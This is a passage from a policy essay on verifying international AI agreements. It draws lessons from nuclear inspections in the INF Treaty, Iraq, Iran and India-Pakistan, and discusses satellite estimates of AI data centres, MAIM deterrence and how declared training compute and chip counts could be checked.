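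The host could try to cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To guard against this, the host has to prepare two sets, and the inspector chooses which to use on the disputed object and which on a warhead known to be genuine. A set loaded to suit the fake would have an even chance of being used on the genuine warhead, where it would produce the wrong pattern. After ten rounds, the chance of escaping detection would be about one in a thousand. Researchers later demonstrated the method on metal cubes, but no treaty has used it, and it needs one warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine.

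### Did monitoring create the trust?

Krass quotes an early judgment that inspections would be "most useful precisely when they are least needed". He thinks that by the late 1980s neither side had a military reason to cheat on the INF Treaty, and that inspections added little to what satellites and spies would probably have found. In his view, their main benefit was to show that Soviet leaders wanted to cooperate. Accepting inspections therefore served more as a credible signal than as a way to detect cheating, because a government planning to cheat would have been less willing to admit the inspectors.

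The INF inspections still built some trust as inspectors and their hosts got to know one another. One participant told The Moscow Times (2012) that a generation of officers and defence workers on both sides had learned to work together and understand each other. Even with better relations, the Americans needed CargoScan to check which missile was inside a canister.

South Africa is a stronger example. It had secretly built nuclear weapons, so other countries had good reason to doubt its claim that it had given them up. It opened its former weapons plants to the IAEA. The Stockholm inspections began while large armies still faced each other in Europe, though Gorbachev's government had already changed Soviet policy.

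In other cases, trust mostly came before the transparency measures. Few people suspected Germany or Japan of diverting plutonium, and the threat of a Russian attack on Western Europe had almost disappeared by the time the Open Skies Treaty was signed. Where suspicion was justified, governments tended to withhold access when others most needed it, as North Korea did in the 1990s and Russia did before invading Ukraine.

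Governments usually accept inspectors when relations are already improving, so these cases are not a fair test of whether inspections build trust. They suggest that monitoring can help two governments that want to cooperate but cannot otherwise check each other's claims. They give much less reason to expect that admitting inspectors would change the mind of a government that has already decided its rival is hostile.

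### From missiles to data centres

Some of this experience should transfer to AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that the nuclear comparison is attractive because training the largest models takes huge, visible and expensive infrastructure. Many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear-related goods that suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Inspectors could plausibly count chips as they once counted missiles. Belfield adds that the case would weaken if developers learned to train such models with much less computing or across many scattered sites.

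Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. An SS-20 served the same purpose wherever it went, but the same chips can train a new model one week and serve customers the next. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say that inspectors would have to identify the models, data and code used, rule out undeclared uses of known data centres, and find any hidden ones. Finding hidden data centres resembles the IAEA's problem in Iraq, but the other tasks have no close equivalent at Votkinsk, where the inspectors never needed to know what was happening inside the plant.

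Inspections at Votkinsk also worked because missiles had to leave the plant through a gate. An AI developer can send a trained model out over a network, or use it without moving it at all. The developer can also copy the model many times, while a country cheating on the INF Treaty would have had to smuggle out missiles one by one.

The parties using an information barrier must agree on what it checks for. For plutonium, physicists could specify a mass and a grade. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the total computation used in a training run, and a device could in principle report whether a run had stayed below a limit. That would not show whether the model was dangerous. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, because an inspector could verify compliance with a technical rule perfectly and the rule might still fail to address the risk.

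## Cases in which disclosed facilities were attacked or spared

Governments have bombed sites in Iraq and Iran that international inspectors had visited. Disclosure helped the attackers only if they could not otherwise have found the sites, understood their purpose or known where to hit them. The inspectors' reports could also have given the attackers a motive by making them more afraid.

### Weapons inspectors in Iraq

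After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The Washington Institute's *Disarming Iraq* (1999) credits UNSCOM with dismantling most of Iraq's banned weapons capabilities. Its inspectors came from many countries. They had to sign contracts promising never to tell their own governments what they found, according to a press report archived by the Global Policy Forum.

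Iraq hid parts of its programmes, so UNSCOM began to study its methods of concealment. That meant learning about Saddam Hussein's special security services, which also protected him. The same information could help an inspector find a missile part or a foreign government attack the regime.

According to the Arms Control Association, the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported on 6 January 1999 that the United States had used UNSCOM's work on concealment to learn about Iraq's security services, and that this helped it choose targets for its December 1998 strikes. The newspapers cited sources in the office of Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general. In quotations collected by the Institute for Public Accuracy, Annan's confidants said he had convincing evidence that inspectors had helped with American eavesdropping, while Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, said it had "absolutely not" facilitated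 spying.

Two days later the Post reported that the United States had acknowledged collecting intelligence through UNSCOM. Klevnas, in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, reposted the article and drew attention to the claim that much of the eavesdropping fell within UNSCOM's mandate and that any benefit to Washington was a side effect. The socialist news site WSWS (1999) summarised other press reports alleging that American agents had hidden interception devices in UNSCOM's monitoring equipment.

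The spying is therefore well documented, but its role in the bombing is less certain. Saddam believed that some American inspectors were spies and restricted their access, according to EBSCO's *Iraq Disarmament Crisis Climaxes in Air Strikes*. In November 1998 he promised full cooperation. On 15 December the IAEA said it had received enough cooperation to do its work, while Butler reported that Iraq had broken its promise. The United States and Britain began bombing the next day. The Air Force Historical Foundation counts about 100 facilities hit in four days. The Arms Control Association notes that the two governments had given the order on 13 December, in anticipation of a negative report.

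During the bombing, the Los Angeles Times and the Washington Post wrote that American planners were drawing on years of information from UN inspectors, and the Wall Street Journal contrasted this with 1991, when planners had only six months to choose targets (all quoted in WSWS 1998). The report in the Global Policy Forum's archive says it was unclear whether the eavesdropping had influenced the targeting. Both accounts could be true, because planners would have learned a great deal from seven years of ordinary inspections alone.

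American aircraft and satellites had watched Iraq throughout those years, so planners would probably have found the large factories without the inspections. They would have had more trouble learning what each building was for and how the security services worked. The inspections probably made the bombing more accurate, but Washington and London had their own reasons to attack. The bombing also ended UNSCOM, and UN weapons inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

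### Iran's declared sites

Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities to the IAEA. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records what the attacks did to those facilities.

| Declared facilities | Number | Affected in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment plants | 4 | 3, and Iran says the fourth as well |
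| Uranium conversion and fuel plants | 4 | 4 |
| Research reactors | 6 | 1 |
| Power reactors, including planned ones | 4 | 0 |
| Laboratories, isotope production and waste storage | 4 | 0 |

Iran had declared every facility in the table, so declaration alone can't explain which ones were attacked. The attackers picked plants that could contribute to a bomb. They also hit two centrifuge workshops that the IAEA says it had monitored under the 2015 nuclear agreement. The agency lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021, so ending inspections did not protect these two.

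Inspectors did not discover Iran's most important enrichment plants. An Iranian exile group exposed the plant at Natanz in 2002, before inspectors had visited it. In 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed that their intelligence services had been watching a secret plant at Fordow, which Iran had mentioned to the IAEA only days before.

The fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, comes closest to a natural test. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the attacks began, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). The agency still doesn't know exactly where it is. If Israel or the United States struck it, as Iran says, they did not get its location from the inspectors. But nobody has verified the claim, and bombs meant for other buildings at Isfahan could have damaged the plant.

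The attackers may still have learned more from inspections about what was inside the known plants. The IAEA had checked Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade, a few days before the first strikes. Governments can use regular reports on such a stock to judge how large the threat has become, so the reports could have given Israel a reason to attack even if they contained nothing useful for aiming a bomb.

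### What Tehran accuses the IAEA of

One of two accusations Iranian officials have made is that the agency helped to justify the war. The agency circulated a critical report on 31 May 2025, its board passed a resolution on 12 June finding Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, accused Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, of facilitating the strikes by making the resolution possible, according to Iran International's *Iran accuses IAEA chief of enabling strikes on nuclear sites* (2025). In a message that The Jerusalem Post quoted, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman told Grossi that he had made the agency "a partner to this unjust war of aggression".

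The dates are not in dispute, but Israel must have prepared such a large campaign long before the vote. The resolution could have given Israel political cover or influenced the timing of the attack, but it is much less likely that the attack depended on it.

Fair Observer's *Iran Demands IAEA to Answer for Its Alleged Security Blunder* (2025) describes Iran's more serious accusation, that the agency passed confidential details of Iranian sites to Israel and the United States. No public evidence confirms this. Four days before the war, Grossi had accused Iran of breaching confidentiality, saying the agency had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and studied the agency's secret documents some years earlier, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025).

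After the strikes, Grossi repeated that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, because of the risk of a radiological accident. In 2021, after sabotage at one of Iran's centrifuge workshops, Iranian officials suggested that the attackers might have used the IAEA's cameras, which the agency flatly denied. France, Germany, Britain and the United States have defended the agency's work as independent and impartial in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). Their endorsement is unlikely to persuade Iran, because the United States was one of the countries that bombed the sites.

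### Access after the strikes

Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law on 2 July 2025. The two agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran cancelled them on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed another resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. FDD (2026), an American think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, says inspectors could still enter several undamaged sites until late 2025. After that they could visit only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, where Russia insists on inspections.

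The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iran reported several attacks on the Bushehr site, and satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor, so continued inspections did not keep the fighting away.

Since then Iran's demands have centred on its security. In August the head of its atomic energy organisation said inspectors could not see damaged sites until a wartime protocol was agreed, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). The board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in September. In November Iran's ambassador in Vienna told the board that his country would not accept bombing and demands for detailed information at the same time, according to Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*.

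Iran's deputy foreign minister also claimed that the request to inspect the damaged sites was probably meant to show how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). He offered no evidence, but inspections can reveal how well an attack worked. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Natanz while the plant was under inspection. Outside analysts used figures published by the International Atomic Energy Agency to estimate that Iran had replaced about 1,000 machines. A covert saboteur may learn more from such figures than from the plant's location, because they show whether another attack is needed.

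The attackers have lost information too. In June 2025 the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which could be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The agency no longer knows where the uranium is. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the four Western governments complained to the board in November that its location had been unknown for a year and a half. By attacking, two governments that had relied on inspections made it harder for themselves to judge whether the danger had passed, or at least gave Iran a reason to make it harder.

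Inspections seem to have protected facilities better when they confirmed compliance. Iran's ambassador cited 16 consecutive IAEA reports that verified the country's compliance with the 2015 agreement, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats*. No government openly bombed Iran's declared plants in those years. But the agreement also limited what the plants could do, so this is weak evidence that openness alone protected them.

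### India and Pakistan exchange lists

In the early 1980s Pakistan feared that India would bomb its enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. On 31 December 1988 the two countries signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations or to help anyone else do so. It covers reactors, enrichment plants and other places that hold nuclear material. Every 1 January, each government gives the other a list of these sites, including their latitude and longitude.

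The agreement took effect in January 1991, and India and Pakistan first exchanged lists a year later. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) confirmed the latest exchange on 1 January 2026. It was the 35th in a row, according to the Indian statement in Rediff's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (2026).

India and Pakistan continued the exchanges through a war in 1999, a long military standoff in 2001 and 2002, and air strikes in 2019. In May 2025 they fought for four days. People online claimed that India had bombed Kirana Hills, a Pakistani site with a history of nuclear weapons work, but an Indian air marshal denied it, and the IAEA said no Pakistani nuclear facility had released radiation. Neither country is known to have attacked the other's nuclear installations in any of these crises. The governments exchanged lists as usual less than eight months after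 the fighting.

Neither government publishes its list, so outsiders cannot tell whether the lists are complete. After the first exchange in 1992, analysts reported that each side had left out an enrichment plant. The agreement has no inspectors to settle such doubts. A government has some reason to list all its sites, since listed sites gain protection, but it may prefer to keep a plant secret if it thinks the other side has not found it.

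It is hard to tell how much the pledge itself has achieved, because both countries had other reasons for restraint. A strike on a reactor could spread radiation across the border, and since 1998 both countries have openly had nuclear weapons, so an attack could bring nuclear retaliation. Each side's intelligence services probably knew most of the other's main sites anyway. Still, for 35 years each government has given its main enemy the coordinates of facilities it badly wants to protect, and this has not led to an attack on them.

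### Data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, in retaliation for American and Israeli strikes that had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. According to Amazon, drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and another landed near a site in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026), though later accounts often say that Iran hit all three. The outages affected banking, payments and other services (Kahn, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called the drone attack the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider.

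Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed a strike on the Bahrain site. In April they claimed to have destroyed it and to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but IntelliNews reported in *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* that it could not verify either claim.

The evidence about motives is mostly circumstantial. Iran was attacking many places in the Gulf, and American data centres were within reach. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude. There is no evidence that it ran Claude in the damaged buildings. By 31 March the Guards were accusing American technology companies of taking part in the war. They threatened 18 of them that day, saying the companies had provided data for the assassination of Iranians.

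Iran could find these sites without an arms-control declaration, because cloud companies tell customers which countries host their data centres and the buildings are large. Such a declaration would therefore have made little difference to the attack, and there is no sign that Iran thought dangerous models were being trained there.

The attack also weakens the argument by Hendrycks and colleagues that openness protects ordinary computing. Openness might protect it from a government trying to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. But a government already at war may hit a commercial data centre because it is valuable, belongs to an enemy's company or might serve the enemy's army. Proof that the attacked data centre only handled bank payments might not have protected it.

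### Safer ways to disclose

Declaring a site that rivals can already see is the easiest step to justify. Foreign governments knew about Natanz and Fordow before inspectors entered them, so declaring that the sites existed gave away little. But the inspections in Iraq suggest that a building's purpose can be more useful to an attacker than its address. A government that declared ten large data centres and identified the one running its most advanced project would reveal something new, even if all ten were visible from space. Listing every site above a certain size would avoid pointing to the most important one.

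A government can also withhold a site's layout and weak points, as the managed access rules for chemical plants allow. Reporting a training run only after it has finished would hide the most useful time to attack. But a rival afraid of an intelligence recursion wants to know about it before it ends, and might not be satisfied with a report months later.

Giving the data to a third party works only if the third party can keep it secure. UNSCOM's inspectors promised secrecy, but an intelligence service still collected information through UNSCOM. The IAEA has a better record, although Iran's alleged theft of IAEA documents shows that a neutral body also has to protect its files from the country it is inspecting. After February 2021, Iran kept the recordings from some of the agency's cameras itself, promising to hand them over if the nuclear agreement was restored. The agreement was not restored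 and the agency did not get the recordings, so the arrangement protected Iran's secrets without reassuring anyone.

An AI agreement could divide control of the data so that neither the host nor the inspectors could open it alone. The two sides could agree in advance which events would trigger its release. Even then, data from a damaged site might have to stay sealed for a time so that a saboteur could not learn how well the attack had worked.

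India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's declared facilities three years before they exchanged the first lists. Iran now wants a similar sequence, while Western governments want inspections first. In November 2026 Iran, China and Russia told the IAEA's board that full inspections depended on "credible assurances" against further attacks or threats, according to Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*.

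A general rule against attacks has not been enough. Natanz was attacked even though the IAEA's member states had already declared in resolutions that attacking peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter. India and Pakistan have promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and each could retaliate against the other's installations if the promise were broken. Iran could not threaten the United States in a comparable way. The United States and China would be closer to the position of India and Pakistan, because each has data centres and the means to damage the other's. However, no installation on the lists that India and Pakistan exchange was about to give its owner lasting dominance, so their agreement has not been tested against the incentive to attack that an advanced AI project might create.

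The attack rule gives a rough idea of how strong such a promise must be. In the earlier example of a disclosure that calms a rival only a little, attacking is worth 64 to the rival and costs it 50. A promise would prevent the attack if the penalty for breaking it, through retaliation, lost trade or damage to the rival's reputation, exceeded 14. If the rival could use covert sabotage at a cost of only 10, the penalty would have to exceed 54, even if the victim were certain to identify the saboteur. With a 30 per cent chance of identification, it would have to exceed 180. A promise paired with declarations therefore protects much better against missiles than against cyberattacks, unless the victim has a good chance of tracing the attack to its source.

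## What rivals can already see of AI data centres

The risk in declaring a data centre depends on how much rivals already know about it. Governments rarely publish what their satellites and spies have found, but private researchers publish estimates. A major power can presumably see at least as much as these researchers can. The fullest public source is a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. At the end of November 2026 it covered 99 AI data centres. Epoch AI estimated that their computing equipment could draw 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, and that cooling and other overheads brought the total to 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

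A few companies run the largest sites. The table gives the IT power, in megawatts (MW), of each company's largest working site and largest planned site, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

| Company | Largest site now | Largest site when complete |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,531 |
| Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 1,925 |
| OpenAI | 824 | 1,750 |
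| Meta | 676 | 1,632 |
| Microsoft | 636 | 2,263 |

The figures go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimated the SpaceXAI site's power at 946 MW early in November, and its estimate at the end of the month was 300 MW higher. According to its *AI data centers*, the record for a single site's power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

Public data on AI data centres have also become much more complete. In 2025 the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. The current database began that November with 13 American sites and about 15 per cent of capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46 per cent.

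### Estimating power and chips from outside

Epoch's researchers learn of most sites from company announcements, news reports and other databases. They then look in satellite images for the cooling units, backup generators and electrical substation that distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Successive images show when builders clear the land and when the roofs go on. American companies also have to file permits with local authorities, and these often list the backup generators and their capacity. Some companies announce a site's power or number of chips.

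If nobody has announced the power, the researchers work it out from the cooling. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the equipment that removes the heat indicates how much electricity the chips can draw. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. A unit's capacity is estimated from its type, size and number of fans, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products.

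Epoch next estimates how many chips the site holds. It usually has to guess their type from what the owner was buying shortly before the site opened. It then divides the site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and networking. If each chip draws 1 kilowatt and the extra equipment brings the total to 1.74 kilowatts, a site with 100 MW of IT power holds about 57,000 chips.

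Epoch AI reckons that about 80 per cent of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The site in the example could therefore easily hold as few as 41,000 chips or as many as 80,000, even if the guess about their type is right. The cooling estimate could in principle be wrong by a factor of two, because cooling equipment can run at different settings. It has been between 77 and 118 per cent of the figures that Epoch could check it against, although Epoch adjusted the model using some of those figures.

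Researchers can make larger mistakes if they misidentify the equipment. Epoch once calculated that a single Microsoft building used 1.5 GW, implausible for its size, and later found that it had mistaken one type of cooling for another. Using several independent sources makes such errors less likely. For one OpenAI site, Epoch had six estimates of power, and the highest was 37 per cent above the lowest.

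The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis, like Epoch, uses satellite images, in its case for a model it sells to companies. Any government can buy commercial images too, so the size of a very large data centre is hard to keep secret.

### What outsiders cannot see

Satellite images show how much power a building could use, but not what its chips are doing. A data centre's average use is typically 60 to 80 per cent of its capacity, and one site can serve several customers at once. AI developers rent many of their chips from cloud companies, and the terms for a particular site are often secret. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates how much computing five large American developers use, but the figures combine research, training and serving customers.

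A large data centre is weak evidence of a dangerous project. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI computing probably goes to uses other than frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Even within research and development, Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that training the finished models takes the smaller share of computing. An intelligence recursion would probably involve many experiments, which would look like ordinary research from above.

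Smaller sites are harder to find. Epoch mostly looks for data centres that will have at least about 100 MW of IT power, with a lower threshold outside the United States, and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024. Its figure of 46 per cent has a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. If power rises in proportion to computing capacity, the sites missing from the database could draw from 4 to 37 GW.

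A site just under Epoch's threshold can still matter. If the record for power draw has doubled every ten months, the largest site in mid-2024 drew less than 200 MW. A site that size would have been a major facility then, and with today's chips it would do more computing with the same power.

Secrecy makes estimates for China much less certain than those for the United States. Most of the sites in the database are American, partly because American permits are often public. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but the estimate left out smuggled chips and computing rented abroad.

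Researchers have to infer the smuggling from indictments, press reports and trade records. For example, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. The H100 is a widely used AI chip that serves as a unit of computing capacity. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total.

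Other researchers have reached higher totals. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares an estimate of about 2.7 million, based on chip supplies and foreign cloud services, with one of about 2.8 million, based on the work Chinese companies appear to be doing. The second estimate involved a good deal of guesswork, as its author admits, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

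Rivals can still learn something about Chinese projects. In September 2026 The Next Web reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was planning a data centre of about 1 GW. Epoch has estimated that a Huawei data centre in China has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceXAI's largest site.

### The observability problem

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that these gaps undermine MAIM, because a state can deter a project only if it can tell how far the project has got. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. Arnold considers chips, computing power and data centres unreliable guides to progress, because a better algorithm, a new model design or a more efficient way to learn from data could matter as much and would not show up in a satellite image. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which needed much less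 money and infrastructure than comparable American models, surprised senior American officials.

Arnold adds that a breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to notice and leaders to respond. Work may also be spread across many companies and sites. At least a dozen American laboratories develop advanced models, and he expects Chinese laboratories to be harder to infiltrate. But Chinese companies increasingly publish their models, so outsiders can learn something about how capable they are.

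Spying can increase the danger. Methods that reveal how close a rival is to superintelligence can also be used to steal the secrets needed to get there first, so a government that discovers foreign spies may not believe they were only monitoring. The government might also spread false information to make its project look less advanced. If a rival found out, the rival would have less reason to believe later reassurances, including true ones.

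Hendrycks and Khoja argue, partly in reply to Arnold, that poor visibility would endanger any race to superintelligence. They add that the threat of sabotage would give both sides a reason to accept verification, which governments would otherwise be slow to allow in their data centres.

MAIM could make the consequences of these gaps worse, even if the gaps would exist without it. Governments that have planned for sabotage and told each other to expect it may act on weaker evidence than they otherwise would. MAIM's early, minor steps are meant to prevent this by leaving time to correct mistakes. That would help if the mistake concerned a slow project, but less if a rival thought it had only weeks to act. The hope that deterrence will lead to verification also depends on states getting safely through the period when they can see least.

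### Harmless services and missed projects

Arnold describes two mistakes a rival could make. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage what turned out to be a national cloud computing service. Or they might overlook a powerful new model design and let China reach superintelligence unopposed. Arnold doubts that either government would distinguish dangerous projects from consumer services accurately and in time.

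Harmless sites greatly outnumber dangerous ones, which makes false alarms hard to avoid. Suppose a country has 100 large data centres, one of which is running an intelligence recursion, and a rival's analysts have a 90 per cent chance of flagging that site and a 10 per cent chance of flagging each of the others. On average they will flag about 11 sites, of which about 10 are harmless. An attack on a flagged site chosen at random would have about a one-in-twelve chance of hitting the recursion.

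Suppose the rival fears a loss of 300 from the recursion, as in the earlier example, and an attack always destroys its target. One attack would then be worth about 25 to the rival. That would not justify a missile strike with a downside of 50, but it would justify covert sabotage with a downside of 10, even though the sabotage would usually hit something harmless. Poor information can therefore prevent missile strikes while allowing a good deal of misdirected sabotage.

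If disclosure cut the false alarms from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the analysts would flag about two sites, and nearly half the attacks would hit the recursion. An attack would then be worth about 143. Disclosure would protect the other 99 sites by making the dangerous one easier to identify. Advocates of MAIM want this, but the government running the recursion would have a strong reason to refuse the disclosure.

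The analysts could also miss the recursion, as they do one time in ten in this example. They could reduce that risk by treating weaker evidence as suspicious, but then they would flag many more harmless sites. Leaders who believe that missing the project would mean permanent domination by a rival would probably accept the extra false alarms.

### What a declaration adds

Declaring the size of a very large site adds little to what rivals can already estimate. If Epoch estimates a site's IT power at 1,000 MW, the true figure is probably between about 700 and 1,400 MW, and a declaration would replace that range with one number. This would hardly help an attacker who already knew where the building was, unless the declaration also revealed what the site was for.

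Declaring a small or hidden site, unlike a well-known one, may reveal to rivals that it exists. Disclosing its address would let a rival attack a site that had been safe because nobody was looking for it. It would also ease the rival's fear of secret projects, which a list of well-known sites cannot do. The disclosures that could reassure rivals most are therefore often the most dangerous to make.

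A government could avoid part of this dilemma by declaring its total number of AI chips but the addresses of only its largest sites. Suppose China declared chips equal to 2.4 million H100s, with 1 million of them at listed sites. Its rivals would learn that 1.4 million were elsewhere, but not where. Before any inspector counted chips on site, they could compare the total with outside estimates of China's computing power, which currently range from about 2 million to 2.8 million. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images and open sources useful supplements to such checks, but less robust than their main methods. A modest hidden stock could still escape notice, because the public estimates are uncertain by several hundred thousand chips.

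The same reporting rule would reveal more new information about China than about the United States. The United States would mostly be listing large buildings that already appear in a public database. An accurate Chinese total would include chips that Chinese companies had obtained in breach of American export controls. Washington could use that admission to find the smugglers, so Beijing might want a promise that nobody would use the declaration to enforce those controls.

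## Technical studies of declaring and checking training compute

Satellites can show how large a data centre is but not what its chips are doing, so a declaration is most useful when it covers the chips' activity. A suspicious rival would also want to check the declaration, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) lays out the basic plan for doing so. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory, and developers would keep records showing how each training run had produced those snapshots. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large stock unnoticed.

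Baker and colleagues have since surveyed the possible methods, as have Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. In 2026 several groups tested or designed parts of a verification system.

### What a declaration would contain

Baker and colleagues distinguish declarations of ownership, which list an organisation's AI chips, from declarations of use, which cover what it does with them.

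| Item | What the rival would learn | How it could help an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at each site, by type | How much the project could compute | Shows which sites matter most |
| Size of each large run, in FLOP | Roughly how ambitious the model is | Little on its own |
| Start and end dates | Whether a run is under way | Shows when an attack would do most damage |
| Purpose | Whether the run serves customers, the armed forces or AI research | Singles out the most important run |

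Baker and colleagues consider lists of chips less sensitive than records of use, because a list gives competitors nothing to copy. They accept that an adversary could use a list to choose targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk. They suggest deterrence and shielding as protection. The nuclear comparison is only partly reassuring, because a missile base could survive an attack or fire back, and a data centre would probably do neither.

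The purpose of a training run is the hardest item to check, partly because the developer could later use the finished model for something else.

Developers already report some information about their training runs to governments. The EU's AI Act requires them to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model will take more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state, but not to announce training runs. A US executive order went further and required developers to tell the federal government about runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. It lasted from October 2023 to January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*).

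None of these reports goes to a rival state. Chinese officials can read what American companies publish under California's law, but the law does not require them to disclose the date or place of a training run. American and Chinese developers must both notify the European Commission if they sell large models in the EU, but the AI Act does not cover systems built solely for military use, which a rival might fear most.

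### Adding up the computing

To check a declaration of use, a verifier can compare it with the amount of work the declared chips could have done. Suppose a government declares 100,000 chips at one site and a single training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 180 days. Assume that each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice, which is roughly 40 per cent of the top speed of an Nvidia H100. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the site could have done

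100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 180 × 86,400 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The declared run leaves about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP unaccounted for, equal to 35 days of computing by the whole site. The chips may have served customers, run experiments or stood idle during repairs. The owner could also have used them for secret training, with enough compute for about six runs the size of GPT-4's, which Belfield puts at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

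The size of the gap depends on the assumed speed. If the chips ran at 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, they could have done 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the gap would more than double to 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An owner with something to hide would therefore claim that its chips ran slowly, and a suspicious rival would assume that they ran fast. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers still have to work out how to estimate the best speed a given cluster could achieve on a given task.

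Most real declarations would leave a bigger gap than this one, because final training runs use less than half of research computing. To address this, Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do. The owner then tries to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation.

A rival that wanted to rely on this sum would have to check how many chips there are, whether they have stayed where the owner says they are, and how their computing time was used.

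### Counting chips

Auditing sales records is the cheapest first step. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe how auditors could trace a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to data centres through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse logs. They rate its effectiveness as low because smugglers can forge documents and hide behind shell companies. Only a few large distributors handle AI chips, but they sell to many small resellers around the world.

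They write about American export controls but expect the same methods to help monitor international agreements. For monitoring agreements, the most useful record may be the total number of chips that factories have shipped, which a rival could compare with the number a government declares. This comparison depends on accurate factory figures, and the United States and China would probably distrust figures from each other's chipmakers, such as Nvidia and Huawei. Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring the factories, but that would not account for chips already sold.

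Next, inspectors compare the serial numbers of the chips at a site with the register, and monitor the site between visits so that the owner cannot move chips elsewhere to be counted twice. Scher and Thiergart think that physical counts and security cameras could be in place immediately if governments allowed access.

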